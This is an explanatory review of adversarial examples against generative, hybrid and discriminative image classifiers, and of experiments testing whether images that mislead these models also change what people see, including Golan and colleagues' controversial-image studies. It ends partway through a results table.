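# Adversarial examples that fool both generative classifiers and people, and what they show about human-like vision

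## Generative classifiers, discriminative classifiers and what it means to fool a person

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as the ten handwritten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they are accurate on pictures similar to those examples. But someone with access to the network can alter a picture, often too slightly for anyone to notice, so that the network gives it an absurd label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. With most classifiers, a person who looks at it still sees the original object, perhaps under faint noise. Generative classifiers, which label an image using a model of how images of each class look, seem to behave differently, because the pictures that mislead them often look like the wrong class to people too. Some researchers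 infer that these models share something with human vision that ordinary classifiers lack.

### Two routes to a label

Take an image x and two candidate labels y, the digits 4 and 9. Handwriting brings the two close together: close the top of a 4, round its corners, and it becomes a 9. A classifier has to deliver p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. A discriminative classifier learns this quantity directly. Its network turns the pixels into one number per class, the logit, written f(x)[y], and the softmax rule turns logits into probabilities:

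p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′])

Training a discriminative classifier only raises the probability it assigns to the correct label. The classifier can therefore rely on any regularity that separates the 4s from the 9s in the training set, whether that is a gap at the top or something no human reader would notice. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. It could be very accurate, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

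A generative classifier learns p(x|y) instead, the distribution of images within each class: one distribution for 4s and another for 9s. Bayes' rule then gives the label probabilities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the prior, meaning how common each digit is, and p(x) is the same for both digits and so drops out of the comparison:

p(4|x) / p(9|x) = [p(x|4) / p(x|9)] × [p(4) / p(9)]

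If 4s and 9s are equally common, the last factor is 1 and the classifier picks the digit that makes the image more probable. For example, if log p(x|4) = −100 and log p(x|9) = −103 (invented numbers), the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of 4.

Now suppose that x is a patch of television static, with log-likelihoods of −900 and −903. The odds are still 20 to 1, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't stop a classifier from confidently labeling static as a digit. But a generative classifier also has the absolute values, and −900 is a strong sign that the image is neither digit. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, use those values to reject suspicious inputs. They argue that if an altered picture of a cat gets the label "dog", then under a perfect generative model either the picture is ambiguous or the joint probability of that picture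 and "dog" is abnormally low. So an attack that gets the label while staying within the range of normal probabilities should produce something that looks at least partly like a dog. This argument depends heavily on the model being perfect, and they acknowledge that existing generative models sometimes give high likelihood to images quite unlike their training data.

### How three kinds of model score a class

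For most models nobody can compute p(x|y) exactly, so generative classifiers differ mainly in what they put in its place.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten variational autoencoders on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder has a decoder, which turns a short code z into an image, and an encoder, which proposes codes for a given image. Together they yield a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

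log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

The first term is high when the decoder can redraw the image closely from its code. The second subtracts a penalty, which grows as the encoder's codes q(z|x) depart from the simple distribution p(z) that the model assumes in advance. To classify an image, one computes the bound ℓ under the autoencoder for 4s, again under the one for 9s, and so on, and takes the digit with the highest value. (The finished model, Analysis by Synthesis or ABS, swaps the encoder for a direct search over codes at test time.) Schott and colleagues also dealt with the television static. They add a small constant η to every class before normalizing:

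p(y|x) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ_c) + η)

where α is a scale that they fit to the data. When the image is unlikely under every digit, η swamps the other terms and each digit gets a probability of about one in ten, roughly what a person would report for an unreadable scrawl. ABS labels 99.0% of ordinary test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a preliminary version managed only 54%.

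The joint energy-based model, or JEM, gets to photographs by starting from a discriminative network. The softmax rule has some slack in it: add the same number to every logit and the label probabilities stay exactly as they were. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put that slack to use. They read each logit as a negative energy, E(x,y) = −f(x)[y], where low energy means that image and label fit together, and they define

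p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Z is a normalizing constant, a sum over all possible images that is far too large to compute. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels Z and gives the softmax rule for p(y|x). An image with logits of 12 for "4" and 9 for "9" therefore has the same label probabilities as an image with logits of 2 and −1, but the first image is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable under the model.

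A JEM thus labels images by the same formula as a discriminative classifier, but it is trained to maximize log p(x) + log p(y|x). Maximizing the second term is ordinary classifier training. For the first, the training procedure makes synthetic images by starting from noise or an earlier synthetic image and shifting the pixels toward higher p(x) in 20 small, partly random steps. It then adjusts the network so that real images score higher and the synthetic ones lower. JEM is a hybrid rather than a purely generative model, because one network learns both to label images and to model their distribution. It reaches 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. Grathwohl and colleagues also describe an optional test-time refinement that moves the input a few steps toward higher p(x) before the network labels it. More recently, *Not Too Generative, Not Too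 Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) made the balance between the two training terms adjustable.

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, supply the third kind of score. Such a model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and in text-to-image systems a caption guides the prediction. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned these systems into classifiers without any further training. They mix random noise ε into the test image at some strength t, which gives x_t, and have the network predict ε once for each caption c that names a class. The error is the squared distance between the true and the predicted noise:

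error(c) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

The method chooses the caption with the lowest average error. Up to a constant, the negative of this error approximates a lower bound on log p(x|c), so with equal priors Bayes' rule becomes a softmax over negative errors. To make the method work, the researchers use the same draws of noise for every class. The error varies widely between draws, but the difference in error between two captions on the same draw is fairly steady, as they show with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog and the captions "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed". The method is still slow, taking about 1,000 seconds per image when there are a thousand classes. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, use a closely related method, in which the model reconstructs the clean image under each caption and the image gets the label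 whose reconstruction is nearest to the original.

The autoencoder and diffusion scores both use lower bounds on the likelihood. If the bound is looser for 9s than for 4s, the classifier is biased toward 4 for reasons unrelated to the image. These models only approximate a generative classifier, and an attacker may be able to exploit the approximation error.

### Altering an image on purpose

An adversarial example has the form x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the perturbation. To find δ, an attacker computes how each pixel affects the model's output, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeats. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct label, while a targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen label, for example so that the model labels a 4 as a 9.

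Limiting the size of δ keeps the result near the original, and that size depends on the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels. Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large L2 distance. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 32 brightness levels out of 255 permits an L2 distance of up to about 49. Some of the human experiments state L-infinity limits and others L2, so their limits can't be compared directly.

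The usual defence is adversarial training. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treated it as a robust optimization problem. Each training step searches for the most damaging perturbation within the permitted size, then trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. Their best digit network kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. A classifier is called robust at a given size if no perturbation up to that size changes its answers, and a claim of robustness must also name the norm used to measure size. When Schott and colleagues attacked the robust digit network, misleading it took a median L-infinity change of 0.34 (on the same 0-to-1 scale), against 0.08 for an undefended network. Measured by L0, however, the defended network was easier to mislead, needing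 only four altered pixels against nine for the undefended one.

An adversarially trained network is still discriminative, since it learns only p(y|x), but its training resembles that of a JEM. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that both procedures use gradients to create images that excite the network, then train the network to respond less to them. JEM is also more robust than a standard classifier, even without adversarial training. Generative modelling and robustness tend to occur together, so crediting human-like behaviour to generative modelling requires separating the effects of the two.

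Nobody can compute how each pixel affects a person's answer, so the human experiments rely on transfer. Researchers craft an image to fool one or more models and then show it to people.

### Three things that "fooled" can mean

The mildest result is a bias in a forced choice. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each altered toward a different wrong class, and asked, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose. When no pixel value was changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the copy altered toward the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that was not used to make the images did so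 on 85.3%. The effect on people is real but tiny, and it does not mean that anybody saw a cat. When participants classified single altered images, they made few errors, even when pixel values changed by up to 16 levels.

People can misclassify an adversarial image when they see it only briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, flashed a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), covered it with a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and had people press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Perturbations of 32 levels lowered accuracy more than the same perturbations turned upside down, so general damage to the picture does not explain the whole effect. The researchers say that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog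 task without a time limit and found that people made errors on 13.5% of adversarial images, compared with 8.9% when the perturbation was upside down. The researchers acknowledge that the perturbation may simply hide useful parts of the picture.

The strongest result is that a person with unlimited viewing time clearly sees a different class, such as a 9 where the original image showed a 4. Schott and colleagues report something close to this for ABS. They describe its adversarial digits as meaningful and close to the perceptual boundary between the two classes, but they judged the images themselves and did not test observers. Golan and colleagues did collect human judgements, on images they synthesized to make two models disagree. Participants rated how probable each digit was in each image and could give a high rating to several digits or to none, so they didn't have to choose a digit.

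Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds, with no covering pattern afterwards, and offered them nine categories. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network led people to report the target class 60% of the time, where chance is about 11%. In a follow-up on untargeted perturbations, viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. This looks more like a change of category than a slip under time pressure, although 800 milliseconds is still a limited viewing time.

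A change of category also makes the word "fooled" awkward. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example by the mistake it causes, and they take the label of the unaltered image as the truth. This definition works when the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. But once everyone sees a 9, a model that answers "9" is arguably right, and Golan and colleagues would not count the image as a successful attack. The case interests people who study vision because the person's and the model's answers change in the same way. From here on, "fooled" appears with the name of the outcome: a forced-choice bias, a brief-viewing error or a change of category.

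### The claim and four views of it

This section examines the claim that images made to fool generative classifiers change what people see more than images made to fool discriminative ones do, because generative classifiers have more human-like vision. The most direct test would be to show people perturbations of equal size made against both kinds of model, but no published experiment seems to have done this.

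One view is that the claim is right and that people and generative classifiers share a method. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition includes some generative inference, a check on how the image could have arisen. A rival view is that the likeness comes from robustness, since the perturbations that worked so well for Gaziv and colleagues came from purely discriminative networks with adversarial training. A third is that it comes from blurred input or other differences in design. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work in which filtering out fine detail gave a discriminative model part of the same human-like behaviour. The most sceptical view is that a person and a model can give the same wrong answer without seeing alike. It draws on the weak and variable agreement that Dujmović and colleagues found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

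## Which model people agree with when two models disagree

All four views have to account for a study that Golan and colleagues published in its final form in 2020. They showed the same images to people and to generative, hybrid and discriminative models, and tested which model's judgments came closest to people's. Ordinary images are poorly suited to this comparison because nearly every modern network reads a clear 7 as a 7, as people do. The researchers therefore synthesized controversial images, which two models confidently label differently. If one model labels an image a 7 and not a 3, and the other labels it a 3 and not a 7, a person's answer can agree with at most one of them.

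### Building a controversial image

Take two models, A and B, and suppose that A should see a 7 and B a 3. The simplest controversiality score for an image x is

c(x) = min{ p_A(7|x), p_B(3|x) }

Because the score is a minimum, it is high only when both models are convinced. The formula also assumes that a model convinced of a 7 can't be convinced of a 3 at the same time. The softmax rule guarantees this, but a person may see two digits in one scribble, or none. To let the models do the same, Golan and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. The score then needs two more terms:

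c(x) = min{ p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) }

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.02 to "3", while B gives 0.90 to "3" and 0.04 to "7". The four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.96, and the score is the smallest, 0.90. If B also gave 0.80 to "7", the last term and the score would both drop to 0.20.

Each image starts as random noise. As in an adversarial attack, a program shifts the pixels step by step, here in the direction that raises the score, until it stops improving. The plain minimum is awkward to climb, because at any moment only the lowest of the four terms matters. The program therefore climbs a smooth substitute,

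c̃(x) = −log Σ_i exp(−α l_i)

where the l_i are the four terms written as logits: l_A(7), −l_A(3), l_B(3) and −l_B(7). With α at 1, all four terms influence the direction of the search. The program later raises α to 10 and then 100, which concentrates the search on whichever term is lowest.

The gradient of ABS's search over codes has no exact formula, so the researchers estimated gradients numerically, comparing the score after a small increase and a small decrease in pixel brightness. They did this for all nine digit models, including those with an exact gradient. If the finished image scored below 0.85, the program started again from new noise, up to five times, and the researchers counted an image as controversial only if it reached 0.75. The search can fail, since two models that agree everywhere on what counts as a 3 and a 7 would never yield such an image.

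Ideally, experimenters would choose the images for which a human answer most reduces their uncertainty about which model is right. In 2020 the researchers judged this Bayesian approach too hard to use without strong assumptions, so they used the score as a shortcut. Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte have since written a review that connects controversial images to the Bayesian approach, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026).

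### Handwritten digits

The first experiment compared nine models trained on MNIST. Six are discriminative:

- Small VGG is a reduced version of a standard convolutional network.
- Small VGG− has the same design, but its training set also included scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs, in which it had to report no digit.
- CapsuleNet and a predictive coding network are recurrent, so they process an image in several passes.
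- Two networks come from Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 and the other against L2 changes of up to 2.0.

ABS is one of two generative classifiers in the set. The other, a Gaussian kernel density estimator (KDE), is about as simple as a generative classifier can be. It stores the training images and centres a narrow Gaussian distribution on each one, so an image is probable as a 3 if its pixels are close to those of stored 3s. The ninth model, CapsuleNet Recon, classifies with the trained CapsuleNet's decoder, which can redraw the input as any given digit. It makes all ten drawings and favours the digit whose drawing differs least from the input.

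Nine models form 36 pairs, and each pair allows 90 combinations of target digits. Golan and colleagues first inspected the resulting images themselves. When both models were discriminative, the images mostly looked meaningless, although each model confidently detected a digit in them. Researchers call these fooling images. Small VGG− produced them too, despite its training on non-digits. Images from pairs that included the L2-trained network showed traces of digits, which tended to match that network's target. When a discriminative model was paired with ABS, KDE or CapsuleNet Recon, the image was almost always a readable digit, and it matched the target of the generative or reconstruction-based model.

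The researchers then tested these impressions on 30 people recruited online. Everyone saw 720 controversial images, 20 from each pair of models, and 100 ordinary test digits. For each image, they rated the probability of each digit on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%. They received no feedback, since the controversial images had no correct answer.

So each person gave 8,200 ratings. A model's score is the correlation between each person's ratings and the model's own 8,200 probabilities, averaged over the participants. No model can score 1, because people's ratings differ and one set of predictions can't match them all. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling. Its lower bound is the average correlation between one person's ratings and the mean ratings of everybody else. Its upper bound is the highest average correlation any single set of predictions could achieve. The researchers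 plot these bounds without stating their values, but report that all nine models fell significantly below the lower bound.

| Digit model | Type | Errors on test digits | Correlation, all images | Controversial only | Ordinary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | generative | 1.00% | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CapsuleNet Recon | reconstruction-based | 0.29% | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| KDE | generative | 3.21% | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
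| Adversarially trained, L2 | discriminative | 1.07% | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Small VGG− | discriminative | 0.59% | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | discriminative | 0.42% | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| CapsuleNet | discriminative | 0.24% | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | discriminative | 1.47% | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Small VGG | discriminative | 0.47% | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

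ABS predicted people's judgments best overall. The two generative classifiers took the top two places on the controversial images but the bottom two on ordinary digits. Wrong labels can't explain ABS's poor result on ordinary digits, because it mislabels about as many test digits as the L2-trained network. Yet its correlation with people's judgments is 0.779, compared with 0.887 for that network. The difference must come mostly from ABS's confidence levels rather than from which digit it rates most likely.

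The overall ranking therefore depends on the mixture of images, and 88% of the images in this experiment were controversial. When the researchers resampled their data to simulate other mixtures, ABS beat the discriminative models only if the vast majority of images were controversial. They defend the heavy weighting by arguing that a large network can match people on ordinary digits just because it trained on many similar ones, whereas images far from the training set test it without that help. This is a good reason to prefer controversial images for studying why models get misled, but a model that worked like human vision would do well on both kinds. The researchers agree that the true model should match or beat all the others on any mixture.

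The results also depend on which models were compared. Fifteen of the 36 pairs contain only discriminative models, and those pairs supplied 300 of the 720 controversial images. Many of these don't look like digits to people, so a model can raise its correlation by reporting no digit. With a different set of models, that answer would have helped more or less.

### Small photographs

Handwritten digits are simple, and people make them by moving a hand, which may give them a special status in perception. The second experiment used CIFAR-10 instead, whose categories include cats, horses and trucks. ABS doesn't work well on these pictures, so JEM took its place. The version in this experiment, JEM-20, makes 20 of the optional refinement steps before it labels an image. Its six competitors were:

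- a Wide-ResNet with the same architecture as JEM, but with purely discriminative training;
- a VGG-16 network that had learned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before CIFAR-10;
- a predictive coding network;
- two adversarially trained networks, one for L-infinity and one for L2 changes;
- a KDE that stored CIFAR-10 pictures.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. Each run had its own 420 controversial images, 20 per pair of models, and its own 60 ordinary pictures. The two runs gave almost identical results.

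The instructions differed from those in the digit experiment. In pilot sessions, some participants had rated every category at zero for any image that wasn't a natural photograph. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that every image would contain "hints for at least one of the ten object categories", asked them to give at least 25% to anything that reminded them of a category, and offered a five-dollar bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognize. A participant could rate "horse" at 25% just because an image reminded them of one. The ratings partly record faint resemblances, so they are weaker evidence of a changed category than the digit ratings.

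| CIFAR-10 model | Type | Errors on test pictures | Correlation, all images | Controversial only | Ordinary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-20 | hybrid | 9.71% | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | discriminative | 12.97% | 0.387 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | discriminative | 18.38% | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| VGG-16 with ImageNet training | discriminative | 4.37% | 0.302 | 0.166 | 0.894 |
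| Predictive coding network | discriminative | 6.66% | 0.274 | 0.208 | 0.812 |
| Wide-ResNet | discriminative | 6.22% | 0.268 | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| KDE | generative | 61.21% | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.133 |

Across all the images, JEM-20 predicted people's judgments significantly better than every competitor. It kept this lead in most of the simulated mixtures, so the result is less fragile than that of ABS. But its lead over the two adversarially trained networks comes from the ordinary pictures, where those networks make more mistakes and so agree less with people. On the controversial images alone, JEM-20's correlation is 0.351 and theirs are 0.340 and 0.337, with no significant difference between JEM-20 and either network.

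This near-tie is the study's hardest result to reconcile with the claim about adversarial images. The controversial images are the ones that resemble adversarial examples, and on them a discriminative network with adversarial training predicted people's responses about as well as a model that had learned how images are distributed. The study could have missed a small real difference. All three models still did far better than the undefended Wide-ResNet, which scored 0.162, but on photographs these numbers don't favour generative modelling over robustness. On digits, however, ABS reached 0.671 on controversial images, against 0.565 for the better of the two adversarially trained networks.

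The images themselves are similarly mixed. Golan and colleagues report that pairs of ordinary discriminative networks again produced pictures with no visible object. Pairing JEM-20 with KDE produced almost natural-looking pictures in which they could make out JEM-20's category. When JEM-20 was paired with an adversarially trained network, its category was often visible too, but some images showed the other network's category, and others showed both or neither.

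None of the seven models reached the noise ceiling, and none was best on both kinds of image. The ImageNet-trained VGG-16, a purely discriminative network, predicted people's responses to ordinary pictures best.

KDE, which had done so well on digits, came last on every measure. It mislabels 61% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so a model can be generative in the strict sense and still be useless as an account of human vision. KDE probably fails here because it compares pixels. Two 3s in similar handwriting share many dark pixels, but two photographs of horses may share almost none. And if comparing pixels with stored examples is enough to predict people's ratings of digits better than any discriminative network, then success on controversial digits doesn't require a sophisticated model of how an image arose.

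### What changes when the network stays the same

The models in both experiments differ in many ways, including their architecture, their training and how they compute an answer. Two comparisons narrow down which of these differences could explain the results.

CapsuleNet and CapsuleNet Recon are the same trained network, but the first uses its ordinary output and the second compares reconstructions. Comparing reconstructions raises the correlation with people's judgments from 0.439 to 0.566 on controversial digits and makes almost no difference on ordinary ones (0.921 against 0.912). Since the training is the same, the gain comes from judging how well each digit could account for the image. However, the reconstruction method may also be harder to mislead, in which case robustness would again be part of the explanation.

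JEM-20 and the Wide-ResNet share an architecture. Golan and colleagues trained the Wide-ResNet with JEM's training code, setting the weight of the generative term to zero. On controversial images, the correlation with people's judgments is 0.351 for JEM-20 and 0.162 for the Wide-ResNet. This comparison is less controlled, because JEM-20 also refines each image before labelling it and the Wide-ResNet doesn't. Generative training also makes JEM more robust, so the comparison can't show whether the generative training itself or the added robustness brings JEM closer to people.

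### Controls for the digit result

Golan and colleagues checked three other explanations for the success of ABS. For each, they judged the new images by eye, and they report no ratings from participants.

ABS has a separate network for each digit, whereas the discriminative models use one network for all ten. This separation, rather than generative modelling, might explain why people agree with ABS. To test this, the researchers built a discriminative model from ten small VGG networks, each of which detects a single digit. It mislabels 0.64% of test digits. Images that set it against the single small VGG often didn't look like digits. In images that set it against ABS, whenever the researchers saw a digit, it was ABS's target. They suspect that the separation is a handicap for ABS, because the networks for different digits can't share visual features.

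Another possible explanation is that the discriminative models had been trained on too narrow a range of images. People learn to see from natural scenes long before they read digits, and a network trained on photographs might acquire more human-like features. To test this, the researchers kept the features of an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network fixed and trained a simple digit classifier on each of its 13 convolutional layers. They then generated images designed to make these classifiers disagree with one another and with ABS. ABS still matched what the researchers saw, while the images generated from pairs of the new classifiers were unrecognizable. The researchers concluded that experience with photographs may be necessary for human-like digit reading but isn't sufficient with discriminative training.

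In the last control, the program started from a real 3, 7 or 8 instead of random noise and altered it until one model classified it as a 3 and the other as a 7. Most of the images that involved ABS again looked like ABS's target digit. When both models were ordinary discriminative networks, the image usually still looked like the starting digit, because small changes are enough to switch these networks' labels.

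That last observation supports the robustness view as much as the generative one. It suggests that an adversarial image for ABS resembles its target class because ABS's classifications are hard to change, which is also true of an adversarially trained network's.

Kriegeskorte now argues for generative inference in human vision more firmly than he did in 2020. In a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, he says the work taught the team that generative computations play an important role in visual recognition. He thinks a fast discriminative guess comes first and generative computations complement it. He argues, correctly, that purely discriminative models could not explain people's judgments of the ambiguous images. But the generative and hybrid models also fell short of the noise ceiling, and on controversial photographs two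 purely discriminative networks did about as well as the hybrid. The digit data therefore support the idea that people use generative computations, but the photograph data leave it open.

### Why this is not a comparison at equal size

A direct test of the claim would start with a picture of a 4 and alter it twice within the same maximum L2 distance, once to make a generative classifier label it a 9 and once to make a discriminative classifier do so. The experimenters would then show people both versions and count how often they reported a 9 for each.

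The experiments of Golan and colleagues differ from this in three ways. Their images began as noise, so people had no original class to switch from. There was no limit on how much the pixels could change. Each image also had to produce the intended responses from two models at once, which makes it hard to say how each model alone would have changed the image.

When an image has to make ABS output 7 and small VGG output 3, a faint pattern that means nothing to a person can be enough for small VGG. Making ABS output 7 takes something closer to a whole 7, so most of the visible structure in the image is what makes ABS output 7, and people report a 7 too. This is evidence that ABS outputs 7 only when a 7 is visible. But it doesn't show that a small perturbation against ABS would affect people more than an equally small one against small VGG, because perturbations that small might not produce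 anything that looks like a 7 in either case.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv for an equal-size test of both kinds of model on people found none. Several studies come close.

Li and colleagues attacked generative and discriminative digit classifiers with the same method, which searches for a small L2 change that fools the classifier. To them, many of the images that fooled the generative classifiers looked ambiguous between two digits, such as 4s distorted toward 9s. The images that fooled the discriminative classifiers looked less ambiguous. But nobody else judged the images, and the changes may not have been equally large, because this kind of attack stops at a smaller change when a model is easier to fool. The altered 4s may look more like 9s only because the attack changed them more.

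*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) is closer to the controversial-image design. In its digit experiments, two classifiers steered an image generator toward different digits, and participants reported which digit they saw. The researchers counted how often people chose each classifier's target digit. This measures each classifier's influence directly, but the images are newly generated rather than existing images altered within a size limit.

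Other experiments perturbed existing pictures and tested people on them, but did not compare generative and discriminative classifiers. Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations against convolutional networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures often mislead people as well, but its conclusion is about neural networks in general. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied robust discriminative networks at the scale of ImageNet in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and named generative classifiers as a case that still needs testing.

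Gaziv and colleagues ran the study closest in design. They perturbed the same photographs separately against four models, with the same series of size limits for each, and asked people to categorize the results. Differences in people's answers therefore can't come from different photographs or larger permitted changes. Small perturbations made with adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted people's judgments, while those made with an ordinary network did not. But all four models were versions of ResNet50, a discriminative network.

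## The view that people and generative classifiers both ask how an image could have arisen

Golan and colleagues suspect that people sided with ABS because human recognition includes some generative inference. In the nineteenth century, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz had already proposed that people see whatever objects would have had to be present to produce the impression on their eyes. If he was right, and if a generative classifier works in a similar way, the classifier should answer "9" only when a 9 could plausibly have produced the image, and a person looking at that image should tend to see a 9 too.

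### Seeing as inference about causes

In *Vision as Bayesian inference*, Yuille and Kersten (2006) give a modern version of Helmholtz's idea. They argue that vision has to work backward from an image to its most probable cause, because different objects can produce similar images and one object can produce many. In their example, two images contain the same pieces of black stroke, which would make a B if a narrow strip across the letter were filled in. In the first image, the strip is white and a B would need an invisible white bar in front of it, so it is more probable that some loose fragments happen to line up. In the second, a black bar covers the strip, and a B behind the bar is more probable than fragments that happen to end exactly at its edges.

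A visual system can't test every possible cause of an image. Yuille and Kersten propose a strategy called analysis by synthesis, in which the system uses simple features such as edges to pick a few candidates, then checks how well each one accounts for the image. Parallel strokes might suggest an E, an F or a set of bars, and the system chooses the F if it explains nearly everything in the picture. They also describe a program that analyses photographs this way. Its fast detector mistakes tree bark for a face, but the program rejects the face because a tree explains the bark better.

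A face seen in tree bark is much like an adversarial example, because in both cases a pattern in the image sets off a detector for an object that isn't there. A purely discriminative classifier has only the detector, so it can't correct the error, but a system with a second stage that checks how the image could have arisen can reject the face. To fool that second stage, an attacker would have to make an image that really does look like a face.

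Yuille and Kersten add the qualifications that Bayesian inference doesn't strictly require synthesis and that a system may skip the check when the first cues are strong enough. They use the second point to explain how people can recognize some things too quickly for a feedback loop to have run. But skipping the check can also make a system easier to attack, because an adversarial perturbation works by producing strong false cues.

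Researchers still disagree about how much generative inference the brain does. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) brought together scientists from both camps, including Kriegeskorte, who worked on the controversial images, and DiCarlo, who worked on the perturbations from adversarially trained networks. Some of its best evidence for generative inference concerns unusual scenes. For example, people can see the shape of an object completely covered by a cloth. A model that combined discriminative features with a generative model of the physics matched people's behaviour in this task better than a purely discriminative or purely generative model. People also learn new objects from a single view better than any of the convolutional networks tested against them.

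The main evidence against this view is the speed of human vision. People can understand a picture shown for 50 milliseconds or less before a mask covers it, which leaves little time to repeatedly compare a hypothesis with the image. The best current models of people's accuracy and reaction times are discriminative, though often recurrent.

Peters and colleagues also describe the compromise that Kriegeskorte favours, and suggest that the brain refines its fast first guess if the image is unfamiliar or ambiguous, or if a mistake would be costly. Masks are thought to interrupt feedback in the brain, so people who saw the masked flashes that Elsayed and colleagues used would have answered from the fast guess, before any refinement. That could explain why perturbations from ordinary networks caused errors in flashes but generally left the original class visible to people with unlimited time. This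 is weak evidence for refinement, however, because extra time helps on almost any theory. Even a purely discriminative observer could use it to collect more information from the picture.

### The search inside ABS

ABS turns analysis by synthesis into a working classifier. It has one autoencoder for each digit and labels an image by checking how well each one can redraw it. The encoder would normally supply the code for the drawing, but Schott and colleagues use it only in training, because it is a neural network that an attacker could mislead. At test time, ABS tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Such a thorough search is possible because each code has only eight numbers.

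Write G_c(z) for the drawing that the decoder for digit c makes from code z. The score for that digit is

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of { −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) } + constant

These are the two terms of the earlier bound, with closeness measured by the squared distance between the drawing and the image. The number σ, which is the same for every pixel, sets how quickly the score falls as the drawing differs more from the image.

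This formula limits how fast the score can change. Suppose that an image lies at distance r from ABS's best drawing of a 4 and at distance d from the nearest 9 that ABS can draw. An attacker then alters the image by an L2 distance of ε. The old drawing of a 4 is still available, and it is now at most r + ε away. No 9 can be closer than d − ε. If we ignore the penalties, the label can't switch from 4 to 9 as long as

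r + ε < d − ε, or ε < (d − r)/2

If, for example, an image's distance is 2 to the 4 and 5 to the 9, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can make ABS answer "9". An ordinary network has no such built-in limit, and its logits can change sharply over a tiny distance.

Schott and colleagues' full calculation, which includes the penalties, guarantees that ABS keeps its label up to an average L2 distance of 0.690 on the test digits, compared with 0.48 for an earlier guarantee that used adversarial training. Their guarantee assumes that the search finds the nearest drawing, which they believe it does almost exactly because the space of codes is small.

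### What attackers found

A guarantee gives a size of change below which the model can't be made to misclassify an image, while a successful attack finds a particular change that causes an error. Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each model and kept the smallest successful perturbation of each digit. The first three columns of numbers give the median size of those perturbations. The last two give accuracy when the size of the perturbation is capped at a fixed limit.

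| Digit model | L2 | L-infinity | Pixels changed (L0) | Accuracy, L2 up to 1.5 | Accuracy, L-infinity up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
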